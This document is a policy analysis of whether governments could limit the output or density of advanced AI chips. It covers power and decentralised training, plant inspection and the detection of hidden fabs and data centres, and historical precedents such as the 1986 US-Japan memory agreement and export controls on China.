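Getting enough power is harder than paying for it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes electricity generation and transmission as the main constraint on new data centres outside China. CNAS found that chips had become a tighter constraint than power for American companies by May 2026, but a rule that doubled the power needed for each unit of computing could easily make power the tighter constraint again.

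China could power extra or older chips more easily. Goldman Sachs predicts that the country will have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, roughly three times the world's expected demand from data centres, according to a newspaper story on Magzter. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants data centres to absorb surplus renewable power. Zuhair, in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency*, cites a Financial Times report that China has also cut some data centres' power bills by up to half, because Chinese chips are 30–50% less efficient than Nvidia's H20. A chip that is 50% less efficient uses twice the electricity, so halving the price of power brings the bill back to the same level. A worldwide density limit would therefore probably hurt American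 developers more than Chinese ones.

By August 2026 Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had computing power equal to 81,000 H100s and used 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another Ascend site in the region, with computing power equal to 108,000 H100s and using 221 megawatts. Either would have been close to the world's largest in Epoch AI's data for the late summer of 2024. But Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest site in late 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

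A shortage of chips limits China's developers more than a shortage of power does. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off foreign sales because it can't meet demand at home. Huawei has compensated for less dense chips by connecting more of them, but it has not found a comparable way to make up for a shortage of chips.

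### Training across scattered machines

Developers might also look for computing power outside a single large cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to do this. First, a large company can split a training run among several of its own data centres, as some leading developers already do. This would help a developer whose less dense chips need more electricity than one site can supply. Second, volunteers and small data centres can join a run over the internet, with nobody in central control.

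Volunteer runs are still small. *Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026) describes training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text). The run took 40 days and 330 contributors, most with consumer graphics cards. It used about 2.6×10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The same group would need more than 400 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Completing it in 40 days would take about 1.3 million such contributors, if nothing slowed them down.

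*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model to nearly the quality of conventionally trained models of similar size. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, and says even that run used AI chips, spread across different places. If the leading models need less computing than outsiders assumed, as Kaplan says, the gap is less than a thousandfold but still large.

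The main obstacle is slow connections, because chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates. A home connection of 100 megabits per second carries about one 72,000th of what a Blackwell processor can send within its rack. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes a partial solution called DiLoCo, in which each site makes larger updates before synchronising with the others. Some newer kinds of training also need less communication. In reinforcement learning, for example, copies of a model can attempt many tasks separately, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that this work is easier to spread out. If reinforcement learning's share of training keeps growing, scattered and outdated chips will become better substitutes.

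### Phones, home computers and gaming cards

Plan A exempts phones and home computers because training one leading model would take 5–10% of all such devices. Astral Codex Ten argues that even the Chinese government couldn't secretly use that many. The risk would grow if an AI-driven boom greatly increased production of consumer devices. At current growth rates, the total computing power of these devices would double by the mid-2030s.

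Under the plan, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could introduce cap-and-trade, limiting total production of consumer chips and letting manufacturers trade permits to make them. Manufacturers could instead redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. The two responses could also be combined, with permits for ordinary chips and no limit on redesigned ones.

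Plan A has a separate permit scheme for robots and computing power in general, which caps growth in total production at fourfold a year (quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*). That cap is very loose by today's standards, since new AI computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected to the redesign idea. One argued that graphics and AI both consist largely of linear algebra, and that a chip that can't do linear algebra is hardly a chip at all. Others replied that AI chips are built for a narrower kind of arithmetic, and that restricting developers to graphics cards would make training about ten times as expensive. Their reply is reasonable for today's AI chips, which an inspector can recognise. But the redesign requires a graphics card that is good at games and useless for AI, and they didn't explain how to make one.

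The tenfold figure also looks too high for graphics cards gathered in one building. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data-centre chips train large models about three times as fast as high-end consumer cards, rising to five times by 2035, but cost more than ten times as much. By purchase price alone, training on consumer cards would be cheaper, though power, networking and the engineering needed to adapt them would offset some of the savings. IAPS thought a determined buyer in China could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years.

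### Which of these would an output limit stop?

| Developer's response | Density limit | Limit on the number of AI chips | Limit on all advanced wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy more chips of the permitted density | Works | Stopped | Stopped |
| Put more silicon in each package | Works | Works | Stopped |
| Fill data centres with gaming cards | Works | Works | Works only by taking cards from gamers |
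| Keep old chips running longer | Works | Works | Works |
| Train for longer or adapt the model | Works | Works | Works |
| Recruit phones and home computers | Impractical so far | Impractical so far | Impractical so far |

The first two responses are the most powerful, and both use a lot of silicon. Huawei's matched cluster needs about 2.6 times as much silicon as the Nvidia rack, so under a fixed quota of wafers, a developer who chose it would get less than half the computing power. A quota on high-bandwidth memory would have a similar effect, because the matched cluster also holds 2.2 times as much memory.

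## Could inspectors find every plant that matters and check what it makes?

Inspectors can enforce a wafer quota or a density ceiling only at plants they know about and can enter. Fewer than 20 plants make today's AI chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processor dies, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC as the other companies near the leading edge.

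Other steps in the supply chain are just as concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging at a comparable scale or yield, and names only three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and sells a few dozen a year. The design software comes mainly from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

The number of plants inspectors would have to cover depends on where the law sets the limit. *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that fourteen manufacturers could work at 90 nanometres, nine at 45 and five at 22 or 20. A limit just below today's best chips would cover the few companies able to exceed it, while a limit at an old node would cover many more. A register of EUV machines alone would miss some plants that matter. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, for example, makes 7-nanometre AI chips on older DUV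 machines by using repeated exposures.

### Will high costs keep the plants few?

Rock's law is the rule of thumb that the cost of chip-making tools doubles every four years, though people usually apply it to whole plants. Gordon Moore attributed it to Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. The table compares the plant costs that Branwen collected in *Slowing Moore's Law* with a price that starts at the 1998 figure and doubles every four years.

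| Year | Plant | Cost, $ billion | Rock's law, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Typical new plant | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2004 | Typical new plant | 2 | 4 |
| 2010 | Typical new plant | 5 | 12 |
| 2012 | TSMC's Fab 15 | over 9.3 | 17 |
| 2017 | TSMC's next plant, estimate | 20 | 40 |
| 2028 | TSMC's "1-nanometre" plant, planned | over 32 | 270 |

Plants have become much more expensive, but far more slowly than the law predicts. Their cost has doubled about every seven years, or every nine after inflation, though this trend is rough because the plants differ in size. By 2003, plants should have cost $10 billion under the law, but they cost about $2 billion. Manufacturers had found ways to raise each plant's output from about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to 40 or 50. Branwen thought a leading plant might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. At the pace in the table, that would happen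 in the early 2040s.

Branwen argues that economies of scale keep the industry from spreading across many companies. The argument doesn't depend on Rock's law being exact, and it has been right so far, since no large group of new companies has reached the leading edge since 2012.

But the argument applies to companies that need to make a profit, and a government can run a plant at a loss. Branwen compares one TSMC plant with the Manhattan Project, which cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars, to show how prohibitive the costs are. Yet the US government paid for the Manhattan Project in secret, which suggests that a government could do the same for a chip plant.

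Staying at the leading edge is harder for a government than getting there once. In a 2003 paper that Branwen quotes, US senator Joseph Lieberman dismissed the idea of a Pentagon-owned plant partly because it would fall behind within a generation or two if the best research moved abroad. That would be much less of a problem for a government breaking a density limit, because it would only have to beat chips that everyone else had agreed to stop improving.

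### From the plant register to the data centre

Inspection would start with a register of plants. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that companies in the key parts of the supply chain declare their production facilities to a central body. To find undeclared plants, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest tracking EUV machines and specialised materials in *Verification for International AI Governance*. If ASML has delivered ten machines to a country whose declared plants hold eight, inspectors know to look for the other two. Scher and Thiergart think such tracking would take one to three years to set up, and they aren't sure any raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

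At a declared plant, inspectors would check that the accounts balance:

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers still on the line

working dies = wafers finished × dies per wafer × yield

Yield, the fraction of dies that work, is the weak point because outsiders have no independent way of knowing it. Suppose a plant finishes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 large dies on each. If 80% of the dies work but the plant reports 70%, 60,000 good dies a month go unreported. Inspectors would have to count the rejects as well and watch the plant destroy them. The tamper-proof ledger that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would stop a manufacturer from changing an entry later, but not from entering a false number to begin with.

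Scher and Thiergart suggest combining cameras, inventory audits, staff interviews and visits, and think governments could set this up in less than a year. Inspectors could also work at the plants permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which Scher cites as a precedent for AI companies. With fewer than 20 plants to cover, the staff could be small.

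After leaving the plant, a chip goes through packaging, testing and server assembly, and each company would document the handover to the next. This works only if inspectors can tell one chip from another. Some AI chips already contain a secret cryptographic key that could identify them, though nobody knows how well it would resist a determined government. Harack and colleagues mention the much cheaper option of sticking glitter on the chip and photographing the pattern.

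*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, but only three include plant inspections. Two include caps on production, and according to the comparison, neither includes plant inspections. This somewhat understates the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who do want inspectors to compare manufacturers' records with factory output. Still, most of this literature is about tracking chips after they leave the plant, and the comparison has no category for measuring density.

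### Why density is harder to check than a shutdown

A plant shutdown is easy to check from a distance. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outline a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips and argue that rival countries could verify it independently. An idle plant uses little electricity, and satellite images can show that nothing is going in or out. They rate this check "high" for technological readiness, meaning no technical hurdles remain, but rate inspecting a working plant only "medium" because a lot of practical work remains.

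Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about plant inspections, which they also rated "high". But they had low confidence in most of their ratings, and they assumed political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. For a density limit, a "medium" rating seems safer.

The moratorium is easy to check only if the whole plant stops. AI chips accounted for about 12% of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025, so a ban on AI chips alone would leave most production lines running, and from outside, a plant making phone processors looks much like one making AI processors. Governments could make such a ban easier to check by closing the CoWoS lines and the lines that stack high-bandwidth memory, since AI chips use more than 90% of both. Inspectors couldn't check a density limit by looking for closed lines, because plants would run at full power whether or not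 they obeyed it.

Inspectors could measure density by reading the manufacturer's design rules or by cutting open its chips. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, which contains the plant-specific rules and data they need to design a chip that the plant can make. An inspector with this kit could work out the highest density the process allows before the plant had made any wafers. Scher suggests having design-software companies also help monitor who uses their tools and for what.

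Cutting chips open needs less cooperation. Independent laboratories already take apart phones and other products, and without access to the plant, a government could do the same with anything sold on the open market. But a country that broke the limit would probably keep the chips for its own data centres, and inspectors would then need access to the plant or the data centre to get them.

Harack and colleagues raise a more basic objection to examining finished chips. Nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. A laboratory would have to photograph and remove dozens of layers, one at a time. Even then, it couldn't prove that any other chip was identical to the one it destroyed.

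This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a hidden backdoor, because a single altered chip might be enough to compromise a whole system. It matters much less for density. The spacing of the transistors comes from the manufacturing process, so every wafer that goes through the process has it, and an inspector can measure it at a few points on a sample and throw the sample away. Suppose a plant runs a fraction f of its wafers through a forbidden process, and inspectors cut open one die from each of n wafers chosen at random:

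chance of catching the violation = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 10%, testing 29 wafers gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If f is 1%, they need to test about 300 for the same chance. One wafer in a hundred is still a meaningful amount of computing power. At the plant in the earlier example, that would be up to 6,000 large dies a month, or 72,000 a year. The formula assumes that inspectors can choose from everything the plant makes, so sampling for density works only if somebody also counts the wafers.

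A limit on performance density would be harder to check, because transistor spacing doesn't show how much arithmetic a chip can do. Inspectors would need the design file or a working chip, and they would have to make sure nobody could switch disabled circuits back on.

All of this exposes trade secrets, some much more valuable than others.

| Step | What inspectors would learn | Needed to check a shutdown? | Needed for an output limit? | Needed for a density limit? |
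|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register plants and machines | Capacity and expansion plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Track new machines | Choice of equipment and suppliers | To find undeclared plants | To find undeclared plants | To find undeclared plants |
| Count wafers, dies and rejects | Output and yield | No | Yes | Yes, to make sampling reliable |
| Read design rules, examine sampled dies | The manufacturing process and parts of customers' designs | No | Only to decide which chips count | Yes |
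| Follow chips to data centres | Customers and order sizes | No | To catch diversion | To catch diversion |

TSMC and Nvidia keep their lead partly through the secrets in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from such companies and their home governments unless someone finds a way to inspect without revealing those secrets. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar worries by covering sensitive parts, limiting access, or weighing and measuring an object from the outside. A density check might suit this approach fairly well, because a tiny patch of a die shows how closely the transistors are packed but very little about what the whole chip does. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the work to a small group of experts from each country under strict security, though those experts would still remember what they saw.

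### Could a country build a plant in secret?

It would be very hard to hide a chip plant. Intel's Fab 11X has 400,000 square feet (about 37,000 square metres) of clean rooms, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. Plants can contain 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water, and one used 55–65 megawatts. To build Fab 42, Intel used 24,000 tons of reinforcing steel and a crane that arrived in about 250 truckloads. The plants that make today's AI chips are newer than these and unlikely to be smaller. Satellites can usually find even a 10-megawatt data centre, which fits into about 2,000 square metres. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for spotting new plants as ready to use.

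A secret plant would also need thousands of people to keep quiet, along with the suppliers who install and repair its machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three checks on data centres that rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These should work at least as well for chip plants, which need rarer skills, and none requires new technology. How well they would work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the plant and how loyal they are. Financial rewards can weaken that loyalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

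In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned that Huawei was buying and building chip plants under other companies' names. Journalists have since used satellite images to track several suspected sites in Shenzhen. Finding the buildings was much easier than telling who controlled them and which processes would run inside. Inspectors would need to know about those processes to enforce a density limit.

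A country that wanted to cheat might therefore do better to use a known plant than a secret one. Branwen points out that counterfeit electronics generally come from legitimate factories that run extra shifts off the books. Occasional visits could miss these shifts, which is a good reason to have permanent inspectors and cameras.

Inspectors would also need the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these "challenge inspections" at any site in any member country, and the country can't refuse, but Scher notes that no government has ever requested one. Governments may be no more willing to request them for chip plants.

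### The chips that already exist

Even perfect control of the plants would not cover chips that have already left them. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore splits enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of supervised chips, bringing every new chip under supervision, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a cluster can be before the methods stop working.

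Koopmanschap and Barten think controlling new chips would work today. There are so few plants, packaging lines and memory makers that governments could track every new AI chip, and they could halt production if tracking failed. Nobody can currently build a secret plant for leading AI chips. This will become less certain as software improves, because simpler chips will be enough to do something dangerous, and the plants that make them can be smaller. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the search for hidden plants does, because the plants would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for by then.

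The record of who owns the world's AI chips is already incomplete. The paper puts the world total at 20.2 million chips. The unit is probably H100 equivalents, because the figure closely matches Epoch AI's estimate of computing power measured in H100s. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

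Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the total to specific facilities. A government should be able to locate more, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would still have no known owner after a more thorough search. Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of chips, which would leave about 300,000 missing. Both numbers are little more than informed guesses.

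Satellites are good at finding data centres that use about 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use more than a tenth of a megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if the owner is actively hiding the site, nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that the 10,000 H100 figure comes from a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

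How much this matters depends on how much computing a dangerous training run takes. The table assumes H100s run at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues propose capping training runs at 10²⁴ operations, and the last column shows a run a hundred times as large.

| Hidden cluster | Visible from outside? | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Usually, if nobody is hiding it | 3 days | 10 months |
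| 1,000 H100s | Rarely | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | Practically never | 10 months | 80 years |

If the danger threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a cluster that could reach it in a reasonable time would have to be nearly big enough for satellites to spot. But a hundred chips could reach a threshold of 10²⁴ within a year, and no known method would reliably find them. Better software keeps lowering the threshold. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, a job that needs 10,000 H100s today would need 1,000 in about two years.

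Research on better software can require even less computing capacity. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new algorithms in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The paper's conclusion about the plants is less well tested than its conclusion about hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that tracking chips through the supply chain would work, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check on each other. They also consider only AI chips, not gaming cards. But their argument gives governments a reason to secure the plants early, because once no new chips can leave unrecorded, the hidden stock can't grow and inspectors have to find it only once.

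## What happened when chip production was restricted or disrupted in the past?

Nobody has capped the density or output of all the world's advanced chip plants. But accidents, a trade dispute and export controls have each held back production for months or years. Most of these episodes affected how much the plants could make, and only the controls on China provide much evidence about limiting density.

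### Fires, power failures and a flood

On 4 July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, stopped production of an epoxy resin used to package memory chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes one estimate that the plant made 60% of the world's supply and another that it made over 90%. Within four weeks, the average spot price of a megabyte of memory rose from $39 to $89. Large computer makers with long-term contracts paid about $55, up from $37 in May.

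The fire didn't reach the chip plants, and according to the industry analyst Jim Handy, manufacturers found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week. Yet the memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995. Handy thinks a shortage was already developing, that the fire quickly made it severe, and that other causes kept it going. Branwen notes that memory prices stopped falling from about 1993 to 1997 and suggests that the fire had long-lasting effects. Handy's explanation is more convincing, because losing a resin that buyers could replace in a week can hardly explain four years of flat prices.

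Power failures have cut output more directly. On 8 December 2010 the voltage dipped for 0.07 seconds at a flash memory plant that Toshiba ran with SanDisk. The plant was back at full operation in two days, but it lost 20% of its production for the quarter, and world output fell by 7.5%. Two days are about 2% of a quarter, so most of the loss presumably came from half-finished wafers that the interruption ruined. In June 2019 a 13-minute power failure at a plant run by Toshiba and Western Digital cut the world's flash output that quarter by an estimated 16%. Neither failure had any obvious effect on density, since the engineers still knew how to make the same chips.

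The flood in Thailand in October 2011 had longer-lasting effects. It struck an area with a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard disks. Shipments took until September 2012 to recover, and prices took longer. Branwen bought a 1.5-terabyte disk for $51 in March 2011. A year later the same capacity cost about $100, although it should have cost about $25 under Kryder's law, the rule of thumb that disk storage halves in price every year.

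Branwen then predicted prices for the next two years, assuming that they would start halving every year again, from $150 for three terabytes in August 2012, but would never catch up with the old trend.

| Date | Predicted price of 3 terabytes | Predicted gigabytes per dollar | Actual gigabytes per dollar | Actual as share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | $113 | 26.6 | 22.3 | 84% |
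| August 2013 | $75 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 58% |
| March 2014 | $56 | 53.6 | 30 | 56% |
| August 2014 | $38 | 79.0 | 33 | 42% |

All four predictions were too optimistic, but much of the error may come from the rule of thumb, Kryder's law. The backup company Backblaze, which buys disks in bulk, saw its cost per gigabyte fall by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, or 26% a year. That is about half as fast as Kryder's law. At Backblaze's rate, a dollar would have bought 36 gigabytes by August 2014, close to the actual 33. So after the flood, prices seem to have fallen about as fast as before, but from a higher starting point. Backblaze didn't get back to its September 2011 price until September 2013, so it lost about two years of progress.

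The decline slowed later, with Backblaze's costs falling only 26% in the two years from January 2015. The flood is an unlikely cause, because shipments had by then been back to normal for more than two years. Mergers had reduced the industry from scores of disk makers to three, which had less reason to undercut each other. Backblaze also wondered whether customers' move from desktop computers to tablets had contributed.

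Losing several chip plants at once would probably cause a longer shortage than the floods did for disks, because the disk makers reopened their factories within months, whereas a new chip plant takes two to four years to build. The two industries are similarly concentrated, though. CNAS counts more than 20 significant makers of computer memory in the 1990s and three main ones today.

A shortage can also end in a glut. Carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the COVID-19 pandemic and couldn't get enough chips when demand returned, which cost them an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Chip manufacturers responded by expanding too much, because customers had placed duplicate orders. A legal limit on output would prevent manufacturers from expanding, so a lasting limit may reduce supply more than past accidents suggest.

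### The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan

Japanese companies increased their share of the market for DRAM memory chips from under 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986. American producers accused them of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices, often below cost. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, doubts that Japanese firms were trying to drive American firms out of the market. The worst price collapse came in 1985, when demand for computers slumped and the memory market shrank by 60%. Japanese firms also lost money in that collapse.

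The United States and Japan signed an agreement in September 1986. Japan promised to prevent dumping in the United States and, in vaguer terms, in other countries. Both governments also said they should avoid policies that stimulate "inordinate increases" in production capacity. That clause restrained government support for new plants but didn't limit what companies could build.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) now had to keep export prices up, but no law allowed it to order companies to produce less. GATT's *Japan* (1988), the report of a trade panel that later examined the agreement, says that MITI surveyed manufacturers and large users every quarter and published a forecast of supply and demand. It then expected each company to bring its production roughly into line with the forecast. Japan said that the forecasts weren't binding and that MITI never assigned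 volumes to individual companies. The magazine Reason, in *When the Chips Are Down*, nevertheless calls the forecasts production quotas.

MITI also handled export licences. In January 1987 it lowered the value at which a shipment needed a licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000. Applications almost doubled, and some took several months to process. Irwin suggests that delays could "unexpectedly" arise for companies that ignored MITI's guidance.

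Many Japanese chip companies at first ignored MITI, Japan's trade ministry. On 27 March 1987, President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports because Japan had not kept to the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*). Some reports said MITI was secretly pleased, because the tariffs gave companies a reason to listen to it.

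Chip prices more than doubled in little over a year, according to Reason, which opposed the agreement. The magazine cites an estimate by the economist Kenneth Flamm that this added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. The European Community blamed MITI, noting that prices had risen in early 1987, contrary to forecasts by the research firm Dataquest. Japan and the United States cited other factors, including a recovery in demand. Demand had grown since the slump, so MITI can't have caused the whole increase. But Flamm argued that some Japanese companies kept cutting investment in new capacity under pressure from MITI even after demand picked up.

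Japanese memory makers benefited most. They reportedly made $1.2 billion in profit on one type of memory chip in 1988, which they could spend on research and better products. Baldwin (1994) writes in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese companies that used chips paid less than their foreign rivals. The American firm Micron increased its sales sixfold between 1986 and 1988, but the American companies that had left the DRAM market didn't come back.

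High prices also attracted new competitors. South Korean firms, which the agreement didn't cover, entered the market faster than they otherwise would have. Tech Monitor described the new suppliers as a success because the agreement had restored normal competition. Irwin regards the agreement as a costly favour to one industry. Both accounts suggest that restraining some producers helped others enter the market. South Korean companies now control roughly 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though much else has happened since the agreement.

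Memory chips kept getting denser throughout. In 1985 the newest chips in the dispute held 256 kilobits, and by 1988 the profitable type held one megabit, four times as much. MITI's guidance came too late to affect that increase, because manufacturers had built the one-megabit production lines in 1985 and 1986, before the agreement took effect. The guidance also concerned prices and volumes, not density.

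The European Community challenged the agreement under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on world trade before the World Trade Organization. In March 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of exports to countries other than the United States violated Article XI, which forbids most restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes. Japan had argued that its requests were not legally binding, but the panel decided that they still counted as a restriction because MITI's requests, price monitoring and production forecasts together put enough pressure on companies to stop them exporting below cost.

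GATT's governing council adopted the ruling in May 1988. In *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*, Raghavan (1988) objected that the panel had relied on one GATT article and left open larger questions about governments that organise a world market between them. Japan later agreed to collect price data only after the chips had been exported (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). The price rules for the American market lasted until 1991, when Japan and the United States dropped them under pressure from American computer makers.

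The ruling suggests that governments couldn't avoid trade law by limiting chips informally. But it concerned exports, and a production limit that applied equally to chips for domestic and foreign customers would raise a different legal question.

### Rules that already limit individual plants

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises chip plants in the United States. Companies that accept the money may not materially expand their chip-making capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years, with exceptions for older kinds of chip. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 regulations, an existing plant breaks the rule if new clean rooms or production lines raise its capacity by more than 5%. The department measures that capacity in wafers, so the rule limits output. A plant could still switch to a denser process and get more transistors from the same number of wafers, if export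 controls let it buy the machines.

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and for years they had standing permission to bring in American chipmaking equipment. In August 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year. It said it would license the companies to keep their existing Chinese plants running, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. The US government then granted annual approval for equipment shipments in 2026.

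This is the closest thing in current law to a combined limit on density and output. BIS enforces it by controlling the supply of machines and spare parts, so it doesn't need to inspect every wafer. The restriction covers only a few plants, whose owners can expand in other countries, so it limits where they make advanced memory more than how much they make in total.

Taiwan limits the density of the chips TSMC can make abroad. In late 2025 officials described a rule that lets TSMC use a process abroad only if it is two generations behind its best process in Taiwan. Previously, the required gap was one generation. TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, while its Taiwanese plants make 2-nanometre ones. Whenever TSMC introduces a new process in Taiwan, the rule allows more advanced production abroad, so it keeps the most advanced production at home without slowing it.

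### How far have equipment controls held back China's chip density?

China has faced the longest and most severe restrictions. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) dates the first US controls on chip-making equipment to 2019. In October 2022 the United States introduced much broader rules, which it tightened in each of the next three years. The rules cover AI chips, advanced design software and important manufacturing machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). The Netherlands and Japan, where many of the machines come from, have also imposed controls, and China can't buy EUV machines at all.

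Despite the controls, China's largest foundry, SMIC, has reached the 7-nanometre generation by using repeated exposures on DUV machines. Rhodium Group thinks the controls prevent SMIC from going beyond 7 nanometres unless it accepts a much lower yield.

Xie Zhifeng, one of SMIC's founders, gives a more favourable account. He says Chinese processors now perform like 7- and 5-nanometre chips, and that SMIC calls its processes N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead of naming them in nanometres. Both accounts could be true. A chip can perform like a 5-nanometre one without being as dense, for example if its die is larger. SMIC could also be making some denser chips but having to throw most of them away.

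TSMC reached 7 nanometres in 2018 and 5 nanometres by 2020. SMIC is therefore about eight years behind if 7 nanometres is its practical limit, or about six if Xie's comparison also holds for density.

The controls seem to have left China several generations behind TSMC, but the gap may no longer be growing. Huawei's manufacturing process is expected to gain 20% in density by 2028. That is 10% a year or less, about the same as for TSMC's next few nodes.

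### How much output has China lost?

The restrictions have had a larger and more visible effect on output. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity at processes more advanced than 7 nanometres is over 11 times SMIC's and Huawei's combined capacity at 7 nanometres. The Chinese plants' repeated exposures also reduce output, because they take up machine time and leave fewer good chips on each wafer.

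Estimates of AI chip production vary widely because nobody outside the companies knows the yield. Rhodium Group calculates that, under its most pessimistic yield assumption, China could make enough processor dies for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027 if it used a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity for them. With a 50% yield and half of the capacity, it could make enough for more than 6 million. Doubling the share of capacity explains only a factor of two in this roughly fivefold difference, so the pessimistic case implies a yield of roughly 20%.

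Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. In its best case, China would roughly match that number two years later, but Huawei's current chips are much less powerful. By their 4-bit ratings, 6 million Ascend 950s would match only about 900,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

A memory shortage may further reduce the number of AI chips China can make. Each Ascend chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and US rules now ban its sale to China. Huawei and other Chinese designers have been using up limited stocks of foreign HBM. China's main DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), aimed to start mass production of HBM3, an older generation, in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers this plan unproven. If CXMT falls short, China could have millions of processor dies but not enough memory to turn them into AI chips.

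SMIC's customers are competing for manufacturing capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes capacity as a more immediate problem for these companies than chip design. SMIC's plants ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was raising its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

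SMIC can do very well financially without making many AI processors, so its finances can give a misleading picture of AI chip production. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Ma (2026) cites this as evidence that China's move to domestic chips is irreversible in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-owned Global Times. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive mentioned were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which don't need the most advanced processes.

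A worldwide density limit would probably reduce output less than these controls have. SMIC has low yields because it makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, which are the best for the job. Under a density limit, TSMC would keep its EUV machines and could make the permitted chips with high yields. China's experience is better evidence of what would happen if governments restricted the machines, as one reader of the AI Futures Project's plan suggested.

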